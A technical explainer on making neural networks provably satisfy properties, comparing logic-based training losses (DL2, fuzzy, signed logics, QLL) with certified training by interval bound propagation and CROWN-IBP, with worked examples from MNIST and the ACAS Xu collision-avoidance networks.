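# Logic-based property losses and certified training with IBP and CROWN-IBP: guarantees, accuracy and range of properties

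## What are the two methods trying to guarantee?

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about a trained network's outputs for every input in a stated range, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Networks trained in the ordinary way often fail such proofs, so researchers have developed ways of training with the later proof in mind. One, the logic loss, turns the desired statement into a penalty and applies it at particular inputs, usually the worst ones that a search can find. Another, certified training, computes limits that the network's outputs provably never exceed anywhere in the range, and trains on those limits. Most current certified training computes them with interval bound propagation (IBP), which pushes a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. CROWN-IBP, a related method, bounds the final output more carefully.

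### Networks and properties

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants. Between layers, the network applies a non-linear function to every number, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. For the input (0.2, 0.3), the first layer produces 0.5 and −0.1, the ReLUs turn these into 0.5 and 0, and the last layer produces the output (1, 0). If the two outputs are scores for two classes, the network predicts the first class. Training adjusts the weights and constants, written together as θ, to lower a loss, a number that measures the network's error on a set of examples.

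A property, or specification, is a statement of the form "for every input x in this region, the output f(x) satisfies Q", where Q is a formula about the output. Nearly all work on the subject uses two kinds of region.

For images, the usual region is a small neighbourhood of one known picture. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, so a network that classifies them has 784 inputs, each between 0 and 1. The ε-ball around a picture x̂ contains every input that differs from x̂ by at most ε in each pixel, which makes it a cube. If x̂ shows a 7, local robustness requires the score for 7 to stay above the other nine scores throughout the ball. The property holds exactly when the true class's smallest lead over any other class, anywhere in the ball, is positive.

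For a controller, the region can be a fixed box of sensor readings that isn't defined around a data point. The best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype that replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks. Each network takes as input the distance and direction of an intruding aircraft, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft, and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen, whereas in the image case the highest score determines the class.

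One of the properties concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, its direction is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), and the two aircraft fly at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. Where the property sets no limit, the sensor's range applies. For every input in this box, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The formula is therefore an "or", because at least one of the four turning advisories must score lower. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, regard this as typical of controllers, where engineers want to rule out an unsafe action without prescribing the right one in every situation.

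The choice of region also affects what a result means. Researchers check robustness separately for each test image and report the share of images for which it holds. They check the collision property once per network, and the result covers every encounter in the box. Singh and colleagues consider such global properties the stronger guarantee, but such properties are hard to write for images because a single pixel has no meaning of its own.

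### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a property and looks for a counterexample, meaning an input in the region whose output violates Q. It can prove that no counterexample exists, refute the property by finding one, or stop without an answer, for example because it runs out of time.

Katz and colleagues obtained all three with their verifier, Reluplex. It proved the head-on property for all 42 applicable networks in just under eight hours of computing. It proved a property about distant, slow intruders for 41 networks after about four and a half days, and timed out on the remaining four. It refuted a property about intruders at a very different altitude by finding an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table.

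Verifiers now compete every year on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN took first place. Because much depends on a verifier being right, a wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 and a timeout earns none. Proofs still carry a small qualification, because many verifiers assume the network computes with exact real numbers, while computers round. Rounding can make counterexamples very close to the boundary of a property appear or vanish. Under the 2026 rules, an input that only comes within 0.0001 of violating the property no longer overrules another tool's proof.

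The running times are long because a verifier may have to consider many combinations of ReLU states. A ReLU is either active, passing its value on, or inactive, returning zero. Once the state of every ReLU is known, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can check it quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in that proof and showed that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

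The construction starts from 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to n variables so that every clause in a list has at least one true alternative out of three. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. For each input x, the network adds ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1. For each clause, it subtracts a ReLU that is zero if the clause is true and positive if all three alternatives are false. The output can therefore reach n/2 only at an input that solves the 3-SAT problem. A program that always decided quickly whether some input reaches n/2 would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

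This describes the worst case. Reluplex never had to split on anywhere near all 300 ReLUs, and modern verifiers first compute quick bounds on the output, then divide the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose to determine whether the property holds. How often they must do so depends on the weights, which training controls.

### Why training on data alone usually fails

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the training examples. The objective doesn't include the infinitely many other points in an ε-ball or a box, so a network can be highly accurate and still fail the property completely.

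Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) measured this on MNIST in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*. They trained a small convolutional network on the data alone, with five random seeds, and checked whether the true digit kept the highest score throughout a ball with ε = 0.2 around each test image. The networks classified 97.6% of the unaltered test images correctly, and the property held at 94.0% of points drawn at random from the balls. Yet a deliberate search found a violation around essentially every test image, and the verifier Marabou refuted the property for every image it was given.

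The contrast between random and searched points would arise even if a score were simply a weighted sum of the 784 pixels. If each pixel moved by 0.2 in a random direction, most of the resulting changes to the score would cancel, but they would all add up if each pixel moved in whichever direction lowers the score.

Controllers show the same pattern. In the 2025 study by Flinkow and colleagues, one property required a gliding drone to pitch down whenever it was far above its intended path. The network steering the drone satisfied this property at 96.88% of random points but at only 34.38% of the points found by a search.

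Networks can still satisfy a property they were not trained for. The ACAS Xu networks learned only to reproduce a lookup table, yet all 42 of those tested passed the head-on property. The result also depends on the size of the region. The 2026 study tested a weaker property on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes and shoes. This property requires the true class to outscore every class from the opposite group (footwear for a garment, garments for a shoe). Networks trained only on data provably satisfied it for 54.0% of the images checked at ε = 0.05, and for 19.0% at ε = 0.1.

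### One objective, two estimates

The remedy is to put the region into the training objective. Instead of the loss at each example, training minimises the worst loss in the region around it:

choose θ to minimise the average, over examples (x̂, y), of max { L(f(x), y) : x in the region around x̂ }

Here y is the correct answer for x̂ and L is the loss. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) traces this min-max problem to 2018 work by Aleksander Madry and colleagues on resistance to adversarial attacks. In certified training for classifiers, L is normally the ordinary classification loss. A logic loss puts a penalty computed from the formula Q inside the maximum, and training adds the result, with some weight, to the ordinary loss at x̂. For a controller, the region can be the fixed box, which is the same for every example.

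The outer minimisation uses ordinary gradient descent. Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification, and training would have to do it for every example at every step. Both methods therefore estimate the maximum, one too low and the other too high.

Training with a logic loss searches for a bad point. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts somewhere in the region, moves repeatedly in the direction that raises the loss, and steps back inside whenever it leaves. The loss at the point it finds can never exceed the true maximum, but it may fall well short. Certified training goes the other way. From sound bounds on the outputs it computes a loss at least as large as the true maximum, and possibly much larger. In short:

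loss at the point found ≤ worst loss in the region ≤ loss computed from bounds

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1, shows both errors. Its true maximum is 1. A search that stops at x = 0.8 reports a maximum of 0.8, so it would miss a violation of the property f(x) ≤ 0.9. Bounding each term separately by 1 gives an upper bound of 2 for the sum, which is too loose to prove the true property f(x) ≤ 1.5. Gradient descent on the search's estimate can therefore leave violations that the search did not reach. Gradient descent on the upper bound may push the weights further than the property requires, which can reduce accuracy.

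### Four measures

A network can satisfy a property and still be useless. Singh and colleagues mention a classifier that gives the same answer for every input, so no perturbation can change its output, but its accuracy is very low. A collision-avoidance network that always advised "strong left" would also pass the head-on property. Any result about a property should therefore come with a measure of the network's ordinary performance. Four measures, each a share of a test set, cover most of the experiments.

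| Measure | A test input counts if … |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | the network classifies the unaltered input correctly |
| Constraint security | an attack such as PGD finds no violation of the property in the input's region |
| Verified satisfaction | a verifier proves the property for the input's region |
| Certified accuracy | a verifier proves that the network classifies correctly throughout the input's ε-ball |

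Constraint security is an upper bound on the share of inputs for which the property is true, because an attack can miss violations. Verified satisfaction is a lower bound, because a verifier can run out of time on a true property. For example, when the Fashion-MNIST networks trained only on data were tested at ε = 0.1, the attack found no violation for 35.8% of images, while Marabou proved the property for 19.0% and left 1.8% undecided. Most of the remaining 15 points or so are violations that the attack missed, but the comparison is inexact because Marabou checked only a sample of the test images.

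Certified accuracy is verified satisfaction of one property, that the true class keeps the highest score throughout the ball around an image. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the ball includes the unaltered image. Verified satisfaction of a weaker property can exceed clean accuracy, because a network that misclassifies a coat as a pullover may still score the coat class above every shoe class.

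Both proof-based measures also depend on the verifier and its time limit. In the 2026 study, Marabou had 30 seconds per question, and any question still undecided after that counted as not verified.

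## How does a logical formula become a training loss?

Gradient descent needs a loss that changes gradually with the weights. A property is either true or false at any given input, and most small changes to the weights don't change whether it holds. A differentiable logic creates a suitable loss by turning each comparison in the formula, such as f(x) ≤ 10, into a value that depends on the network's output, and combining these values with rules for "and", "or" and "not".

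Once somebody has written the formula and chosen a logic, training repeats four steps for each batch of examples:

1. Search the region belonging to each example for the input with the highest logic loss.
2. Compute the logic loss at that input, and the ordinary prediction loss at the example itself.
3. Multiply the logic loss by a balancing factor λ and add it to the prediction loss.
4. Change the network's weights by a small step that lowers the total.

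The search starts again for each batch because the previous update has slightly changed the network. The choice of logic affects both the search and the weight update because both use the gradient of the same loss.

### DL2

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, designed a logic specifically for neural networks. Its values start at zero, which means that the formula holds, and grow with the size of the violation. Four rules do most of the work:

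| Formula | DL2 loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a ≠ b | a fixed positive constant if a = b, otherwise 0 |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

DL2 builds the other comparisons from these. For example, a < b becomes "a ≤ b and a ≠ b".

Suppose a network has a single output f, and the property requires 5 ≤ f ≤ 10. This is an "and" of two comparisons, so the loss is max(0, 5 − f) + max(0, f − 10). If f = 12, the first term is 0 and the second is 2, so the loss is 2. Above 10, the loss rises by the same amount as f, so gradient descent pushes f down towards 10. If f = 7, both terms are 0, so the loss is 0.

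DL2 losses are never negative, so a sum of losses is zero only if every term is zero. A product of losses is zero if any factor is zero. The DL2 loss of a formula is therefore zero exactly when the formula holds at the given input.

For example, the head-on property of ACAS Xu requires at least one of the four turning advisories to score lower than "clear of conflict". Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 1 and the turning advisories score 1.5, 2, 3 and 4. The four comparisons fail by 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, and the loss is the product of these violations, 3. The slope with respect to each violation is the product of the other three, which is 6 for the advisory scoring 1.5 and 1 for the advisory scoring 4. Gradient descent therefore pushes hardest on the advisory that needs the least change, and the loss drops to zero once any of the four scores less than 1.

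DL2 handles negation by rewriting the formula until "not" applies only to single comparisons, which it then reverses. For example, "not (5 ≤ f and f ≤ 10)" becomes "f < 5 or f > 10". The loss is 2 × 3 = 6 at f = 7, 4 × 1 = 4 at f = 9, and 0 at f = 12, where the negated formula is true. The rewriting is necessary because a DL2 loss is zero whenever a formula holds, by whatever margin, so no rule could compute the loss of "not A" from the loss of A.

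### Fuzzy logics

Fuzzy logics give every formula a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). In the most common version, the truth of "not A" is 1 minus the truth of A. The training loss is 1 minus the truth of the whole formula.

Most fuzzy logics have no rule for comparing two numbers, so researchers have to add one. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, set the truth of a ≤ b to

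1 − max(a − b, 0) / (|a| + |b|).

This measures the violation relative to the size of the numbers. "21 ≤ 20" and "21,000 ≤ 20,000" have the same truth value, but their DL2 losses are 1 and 1,000. For the range property at f = 12, "5 ≤ 12" has truth value 1 and "12 ≤ 10" has truth value 1 − 2/22, or about 0.91.

The logics differ mainly in how they combine such values. Gödel logic takes the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", while product logic takes xy and x + y − xy. At f = 12 both give the range property a truth of 0.91 and hence a loss of 0.09, because only one of the comparisons fails. They give different results when two conditions fail together. If the truth values are 0.1 and 0.2 and the second improves to 0.9, the Gödel value for "and" stays at 0.1, while the product value rises from 0.02 to 0.09. However, the slope of the product with respect to x is y, so if both conditions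 are nearly false, both slopes are close to zero and training makes little progress.

Łukasiewicz logic, which uses max(0, x + y − 1) for "and", is worse in this respect. This expression stays at zero whenever the two truth values add up to less than 1, and those cases most need correcting.

Implications create a different problem, because "if A then B" also holds whenever A is false. Flinkow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on a rule with two parts. One part applied when the network gave the even digits a combined probability at or above a set threshold, and the other applied when the odd digits reached that threshold. Each part should have applied to about half the images. With four of the fuzzy logics, the trained networks never met the condition for one of the parts, so they satisfied that part without learning the intended behavior.

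### Signed logics

DL2 gives the range property the same loss at f = 7 and at f = 9.9, although a small change to the input could push f past 10 in the second case. Signed logics distinguish the two by dropping the cut-off at zero. They translate a ≤ b into a − b, which is positive if the comparison fails, negative if it holds, and more negative as a falls further below b.

The idea comes from signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating what a system must do over time, for example that a robot must visit two places every four seconds. Each STL formula has a robustness metric, which is positive when the formula holds and whose size measures the margin. A loss has the opposite sign. When a formula joins two conditions with "and", the traditional metric takes the smaller of their margins. For the range property at f = 7, the margins are 2 and 3, so the metric is 2. At f = 9.9 it is 0.1,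 and at f = 12 it is −2.

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, objected to using the minimum for "and" because, when several conditions are equally far from holding, improving only one of them doesn't change the minimum. They called an "and" shadow-lifting if raising any one of its parts raises the value of the whole whenever all the parts have the same non-zero value.

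Their replacement is a weighted average that leans towards the lowest value. Let m be the smallest of the margins r₁, …, rₙ, and let dᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/m. The value of the "and" is then

- Σ rᵢ e^(−νdᵢ) / Σ e^(−νdᵢ) if m is positive,
- Σ m e^(dᵢ) e^(νdᵢ) / Σ e^(νdᵢ) if m is negative,
- 0 if m is zero.

The parameter ν determines how close the result is to the plain minimum. With ν = 3, which Varnai and Dimarogonas used in their simulation, the range property at f = 7 has the value 2.18 instead of 2.

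However, Varnai and Dimarogonas showed that an "and" with all the properties they wanted cannot always rise when one of its parts rises. For example, if two conditions are both at −1 and ν is again 3, raising one to −0.6 lifts the whole from −1 to −0.92, but raising it further to 1 brings the whole back to almost exactly −1. In their test, a simulated robot had to keep returning to two nearby regions. The new metric led to success 20–25% sooner than the minimum did, but without any extra guidance it found a workable route in only 60% of runs, against 84% for the minimum. The test used reinforcement learning on a single small task, so it is weak evidence about training classifiers.

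The new "and" is also not associative, so grouping the same conditions differently can change the result. No "and" can be associative, shadow-lifting and idempotent, meaning that "A and A" has the same value as A. If an "and" is associative and idempotent, the margins {1, 1, 1.1} and {1, 1.1, 1.1} both reduce to {1, 1.1} and must receive the same value, but a shadow-lifting "and" should rate the second set higher. DL2's "and" is associative but not idempotent, so writing a condition twice doubles its penalty. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) compared fuzzy logics, DL2 and STL in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks each step by computer, and found that none of them has every desirable property.

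Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which Flinkow and colleagues published in May 2026, also gives up idempotence, but much less of it. Lower values again mean "more true", and zero is the boundary. For two parts with values a and b,

- "a and b" = (1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)),
- "a or b" = −(1/p) log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)).

As the hardness p grows, "and" approaches the larger of the two violations, and "or" approaches the smaller. "A and A" equals A plus the constant log(2)/p, so repeating a condition doesn't change the slope.

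At f = 7, the comparisons in the range property have the values −2 and −3. With p = 1, their "and" is log(e⁻² + e⁻³), or about −1.69. The comparison closer to failing gets 0.73 of the slope, and the other gets 0.27. Both shares are positive for any finite values, so every condition has some influence on training.

| Loss for 5 ≤ f ≤ 10 | f = 12 | f = 9.9 | f = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
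| Product logic | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| STL, ν = 3, sign reversed | 2.00 | −0.10 | −2.18 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 2.00 | −0.09 | −1.69 |

The smoothing makes the sign of a QLL value unreliable near the boundary. If two conditions both hold with a value of −0.1, their "and" at p = 1 is +0.59, which looks like a violation. If both fail by 0.1, their "or" is −0.59, which looks like success. With p = 10 both signs are correct, because the error for two conditions is at most log(2)/p, or about 0.07. Flinkow and colleagues prove that the sign always matches the truth of the formula only as p goes to infinity.

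### Searching the region

A logic gives the loss at a single input, so PGD searches the region for the input with the highest loss. It follows the gradient of the logic loss while the network's weights stay fixed. If a step leaves the region, PGD moves to the nearest point inside it, which is called projection. For an ε-ball of pixels, projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value, and to between 0 and 1 so that the image stays valid. After a fixed number of steps, training uses the highest-loss point found.

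DL2 takes simple regions, such as "x is within ε of x̂", out of the formula and enforces them by projection. In principle the region could stay in the formula, but Fischer and colleagues explain that this works badly because the search for a counterexample would then have to lower the sum of two penalties, one for leaving the region and one for satisfying the output condition. The two can differ greatly in size, and gradient methods then tend to reduce one and neglect the other.

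The search slows training. In the DL2 experiments, constraints that referred only to training examples roughly doubled the time per pass through the data, while constraints over whole regions increased it about tenfold.

The outcome also depends on the settings, since PGD can miss existing violations if the step size is badly chosen. The 2024 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues therefore used AutoPGD, which adjusts the step size as it goes, with 20 to 40 moves and 3 to 70 random restarts.

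### Why a flat loss weakens the search

Suppose a property requires f(x) ≤ 10, and the search for a violation starts at an input where f = 7. The DL2 loss is 0 there and at all nearby inputs, so its gradient is zero and the search cannot use it to choose a direction, even if f reaches 12 elsewhere in the region. Fuzzy losses have the same defect because a truth value cannot rise above 1. A signed loss, f − 10, is −3 at the starting point and rises with f, so the search can climb towards the violation.

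If the search misses a violation and returns a point where the property holds, the logic loss and its slope are both zero. The example then contributes nothing to the logic part of the weight update, and the violation is still there when the next search begins. As training makes the property hold at more points, the loss becomes flat over more of the region, so the search gets weaker as the remaining violations get harder to find. Random restarts help only if one lands on or near a violation, which is unlikely with hundreds of pixels.

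The 2026 study by Flinkow and colleagues tests this fairly cleanly. One of its MNIST properties requires the true digit's score to stay above a fixed threshold. The formula has no "and" or "or", so DL2 and QLL differ only in whether they cut the comparison off at zero. On networks trained with DL2, an attack that used the DL2 loss found no violations for any test image, but an attack that used the QLL loss found violations for 37.3% of the images. On networks trained with QLL, neither attack found any violations, and a verifier proved the property far more often. Flinkow and colleagues suggest two causes, the vanishing slope and a better match between the ranges of the signed loss and the prediction loss, but their experiment doesn't separate them.

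The defect comes from having the search maximise the loss of the property, as in the training objectives of the 2024 and 2026 studies, and not from DL2 itself. Fischer and colleagues instead had the search minimise the loss of the negated property. The negation of f(x) ≤ 10 is f(x) > 10, whose loss is 3 at f(x) = 7 and falls as f(x) rises, so the search has a slope to follow. This loss becomes flat only once the search has found a violation, so the search may stop at a mild violation and miss a worse one.

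The negated loss solves the problem only for the search. The weight update still uses the loss of the property itself, which has no slope where the property barely holds. A DL2 update therefore never adds a safety margin beyond the boundary unless the user writes one into the formula, for example by requiring f(x) ≤ 9. Signed losses fall as the margin widens, so they still compete with the prediction loss after the property holds.

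### From ε-balls to boxes

Most experiments with logic losses have used ε-balls around training images. These suit pixels, which all have the same scale, but not a controller whose inputs include a distance in feet and an angle in radians. The DL2 system allowed boxes in principle, though its experiments used only balls. Flinkow and colleagues made general boxes part of the method in their 2025 framework.

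Their properties have the form "if P(x), then Q(f(x))". A differentiable logic translates only Q into a loss. P describes the region by giving each input its own lower and upper limit. In the head-on property, PGD would therefore clip the intruder's distance to its limits in feet and its direction to its limits in radians. The ε-ball is the special case in which the limits lie ε on either side of a data point.

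P may contain "and", "or" and "not", which Flinkow and colleagues translate into the intersection, union and complement of regions. The intersection of two boxes is either a box or empty, but their union usually isn't a box. The published code stores only one lower and one upper limit for each input, so a user would have to split a property over two separate boxes into two properties.

Boxes also cannot describe limits that depend on one another. The drone in the 2025 study is supposed to glide along the line y = −x, so whether it is far above its path depends on both coordinates. The positions far above the path fill one side of a slanted line, a region that no box with constant limits can match. The study used local properties, defined relative to individual data points.

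### Balancing the two losses

The total loss is the prediction loss plus λ times the logic loss. A value of λ that works well for one logic may be useless for another. A fuzzy loss never exceeds 1, whereas a DL2 loss has no upper limit and multiplies violations together when the formula contains "or". The network fails to learn the property if λ is too small and fails to learn its task if λ is too large. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan chose λ by grid search in an earlier comparison of logics. They later considered that comparison unfair because the search was slow and unlikely to find the best value for each logic.

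Their 2024 study used GradNorm, a method from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. GradNorm learns the balancing factors, adjusting them whenever one loss's gradient becomes too large or too small compared with the other's, so that both tasks progress at similar rates.

The 2026 study by Flinkow and colleagues used a direct formula inspired by the same idea:

λ = α × (length of the prediction loss's gradient) / (length of the logic loss's gradient)

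Here the gradient is the list of slopes with respect to all the network's weights, and α is 0.5. If the prediction gradient has length 2 and the logic gradient has length 8, then λ = 0.5 × 2/8 = 0.125. Multiplying the logic gradient by λ reduces its length to 1, half that of the prediction gradient.

The formula makes different logics comparable because it removes the scale of each loss and keeps only the direction in which it pushes the weights. But this also keeps the logic loss from fading as violations become rare. Unless its gradient is exactly zero, it contributes a gradient half as long as the prediction gradient, whether the batch contains one small violation or hundreds of large ones. If a batch has no violations under DL2, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined, so an implementation must handle that case separately. The study kept α at 0.5 for every logic and tuned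 nothing for individual logics. All the logics therefore had the same conditions, but some might have done better with a different setting.

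## How do IBP and CROWN-IBP train on bounds?

Certified training computes its loss from sound bounds, whereas a logic loss relies on a search. Matthew Mirman and colleagues first trained networks on interval bounds in 2018. Later that year, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues made the approach work much better in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods.

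### Interval bound propagation

IBP starts with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each input. For an ε-ball these are x̂ − ε and x̂ + ε, and for a controller they are the sides of the box. Each interval has a centre μ = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2.

A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a list of constants b. The centre passes through the layer like any other input:

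μ′ = Wμ + b

The radius follows a different rule. If one input can move by r in either direction, its contribution to a weighted sum can move by |w| × r. In the worst case all the contributions push the sum the same way, so they add up whatever the signs of the weights:

r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′.

ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so its lowest output comes from the lower limit l and its highest from the upper limit u. IBP therefore applies ReLU to both limits to get the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). It repeats these two rules until it reaches the network's output.

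The function f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 2, is a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. Between −1 and 0 the second ReLU is zero, and f rises from 0 to 1. Above 0 both ReLUs rise together, so f stays at 1. The true range of the output is therefore 0 to 1. IBP gives:

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 to 2 |
| x + 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 to 3 |
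| ReLU(x + 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 to 3 |
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| f(x) | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 to 3 |

An output of 3 would require ReLU(x + 1) to be 3, which needs x = 2, and ReLU(x) to be 0, which needs x ≤ 0, so no input can produce it. IBP doesn't rule it out because, after the first layer, it keeps only an interval for each unit and not the fact that both units depend on the same x. The bounds are still sound, because they contain the true range, but they are five times as far apart as they need to be.

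### From bounds to a loss

For a classifier, IBP computes an upper bound dᵢ on the score of each wrong class i minus the score of the true class y. If every dᵢ is negative, the classifier predicts y everywhere in the region, so IBP has proved local robustness for that image.

Gowal and colleagues get a tighter dᵢ by making the subtraction between the two classes' scores part of the last layer, instead of subtracting the true class's lower limit from the other class's upper limit. Suppose the last layer computes the true class's score as h + 1 and the other class's score as h, where h lies between 0 and 2. The separate intervals are 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, so subtracting the limits gives an upper bound of 2 − 1 = 1 on the other class's lead, and the proof fails. If the subtraction is part of the last layer, h cancels and the lead is exactly −1. In their experiments, this change gave a small but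 consistent improvement.

The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, depends only on these leads:

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(score of i − score of y)), summed over the wrong classes i

It rises whenever a lead rises. Putting the upper bounds in place of the leads therefore gives a number at least as large as the loss at any input in the region:

certified loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(dᵢ)) ≥ worst loss in the region

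With three classes and bounds of 1 and −2, the certified loss is 1.35. If training lowers the first bound to −1, the loss falls to 0.41 and the image becomes provably robust.

The certified loss can exceed the true worst loss for two reasons. Each dᵢ may be too high, as in the small network, and different classes may come closest to winning at different inputs. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) points out that the bounds generally don't correspond to any particular perturbed input. PGD, by contrast, always returns an actual input.

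Gradient descent can lower the certified loss directly because IBP consists only of multiplications, additions, absolute values and ReLUs. Since r′ = |W| r, the derivative of a unit's radius with respect to one of its weights has the sign of that weight and the size of the incoming radius. Shrinking the weights therefore narrows the intervals, especially when the inputs they multiply have wide intervals, but separating the classes usually requires larger weights.

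### CROWN-IBP

In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) kept IBP for the inner layers and used a more careful calculation for the output. The calculation comes from CROWN, a verification method that replaces every ReLU with straight lines.

The first step is an ordinary IBP pass, which gives an interval from l to u for the input z of every ReLU. A ReLU is active throughout the region if l is at least 0, and inactive if u is at most 0. Only the ReLUs whose interval contains zero in its interior are undecided, and for these CROWN uses two lines:

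αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is greater than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

The second step works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of ReLUs. To get an upper bound, the method replaces each positively weighted ReLU with its upper line and each negatively weighted ReLU with its lower line. The result is a linear expression in the inputs of those ReLUs. Those inputs are weighted sums of the ReLUs one layer earlier, so the method substitutes again and continues until only the network's inputs are left. It inserts the limits of the box only after the last substitution.

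In the small network, the first ReLU's input lies between 0 and 3, so this ReLU is active. The second ReLU's input lies between −1 and 2, so this one is undecided. Since 2 is greater than 1, its lower line has slope 1 and is simply x. The second ReLU has weight −1 in the output, so the upper bound uses the lower line:

f(x) ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1

This is the true maximum, whereas IBP gave 3. The two occurrences of x cancel because the backward pass expresses everything in terms of x before it substitutes any limits. The lower bound uses the upper line, ⅔(x + 1), and gives f(x) ≥ (x + 1)/3, which is never below 0, the true minimum.

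CROWN-IBP's bounds can be looser than IBP's, however. For −ReLU(x) on the same interval, IBP finds the true maximum, 0. CROWN-IBP replaces the ReLU with the line x, which is −1 at the left end, so its upper bound is 1.

### What the bounds cost

IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, one for the centres and one for the radii. When Gowal and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, each epoch (one pass through the training data) took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, and 8.5 seconds with training on inputs found by a seven-step PGD attack. An earlier certified method based on linear bounds took two minutes per epoch.

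Full CROWN computes linear bounds throughout the network, which takes a lot of computation. It runs a separate backward calculation for every inner unit because it needs an interval for each undecided ReLU. For a network with L layers of n units, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly Ln times as much computation as an ordinary pass. CROWN-IBP gets the inner intervals from IBP and works backwards only from the output, so its backward pass takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass per class.

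That is acceptable for ten classes but not for a thousand. A later shortcut called loss fusion removes the dependence on the number of classes by bounding the loss directly instead of bounding each class's lead separately. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) timed this version on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With a seven-layer network on one graphics card, an epoch took 30 seconds with ordinary training, 55 with IBP and 79 with CROWN-IBP. Loss fusion may reduce quality, since Kaulen and colleagues ran CROWN-IBP without it on CIFAR-10 because the results were generally better.

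### The training schedule

Neither method works well if training starts at the full ε. An untrained network's bounds are so loose that the certified loss does little to guide training, and Zhang and colleagues report that training with IBP alone often diverges. Researchers therefore change up to three quantities during training.

The first is ε, which grows slowly from 0 to its target during the ramp-up. Before that, training often begins with a few epochs on the ordinary loss, called the warm-up. At ε = 0 every interval is a single point and the certified loss equals the ordinary loss, so the task gets harder gradually. Gowal and colleagues tested training without this schedule and concluded that the schedule was necessary. The target may be larger than the ε used for testing. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.4 and tested them at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

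The second quantity, κ, divides the objective between the ordinary loss and the certified one:

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (certified loss)

Gowal and colleagues lowered κ from 1 to ½ during training. The final value determines how much clean accuracy the network loses. In one CROWN-IBP experiment on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 (eight of the 255 steps between a pixel's darkest and brightest values), stopping at ½ instead of 0 raised clean accuracy from 44.7% to 54.5% but lowered certified accuracy from 32.2% to 30.5%.

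Some later work dropped the gradual change in κ. In 2026 Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically over all the settings and found that dropping it had been a mistake, at least for IBP and CROWN-IBP. The best networks spent more of their training on the ordinary loss than was usual in recent work, and often had longer warm-up and ramp-up phases.

CROWN-IBP has a third quantity, β, which mixes the two kinds of bound:

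bound used = β × (CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β) × (IBP bound)

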